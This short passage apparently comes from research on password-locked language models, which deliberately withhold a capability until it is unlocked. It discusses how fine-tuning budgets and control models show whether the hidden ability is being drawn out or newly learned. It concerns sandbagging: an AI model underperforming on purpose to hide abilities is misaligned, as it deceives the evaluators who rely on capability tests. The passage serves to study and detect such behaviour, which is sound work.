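Unlike a successful attack, a failed attack is more informative after thousands of steps than after one, provided that the model still works normally. A model that does not recover the suppressed capability after one step may only need a second.

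Testing several budgets is more informative than reporting only the largest. On tasks with written answers, password-locked models did little better with 512 demonstrations than with 4, as one would expect if the first few had already brought out the ability. Steady improvement over thousands of examples looks more like the model is learning a new ability, though a damaged model might also recover slowly. Running a control model at each budget would help distinguish these cases.
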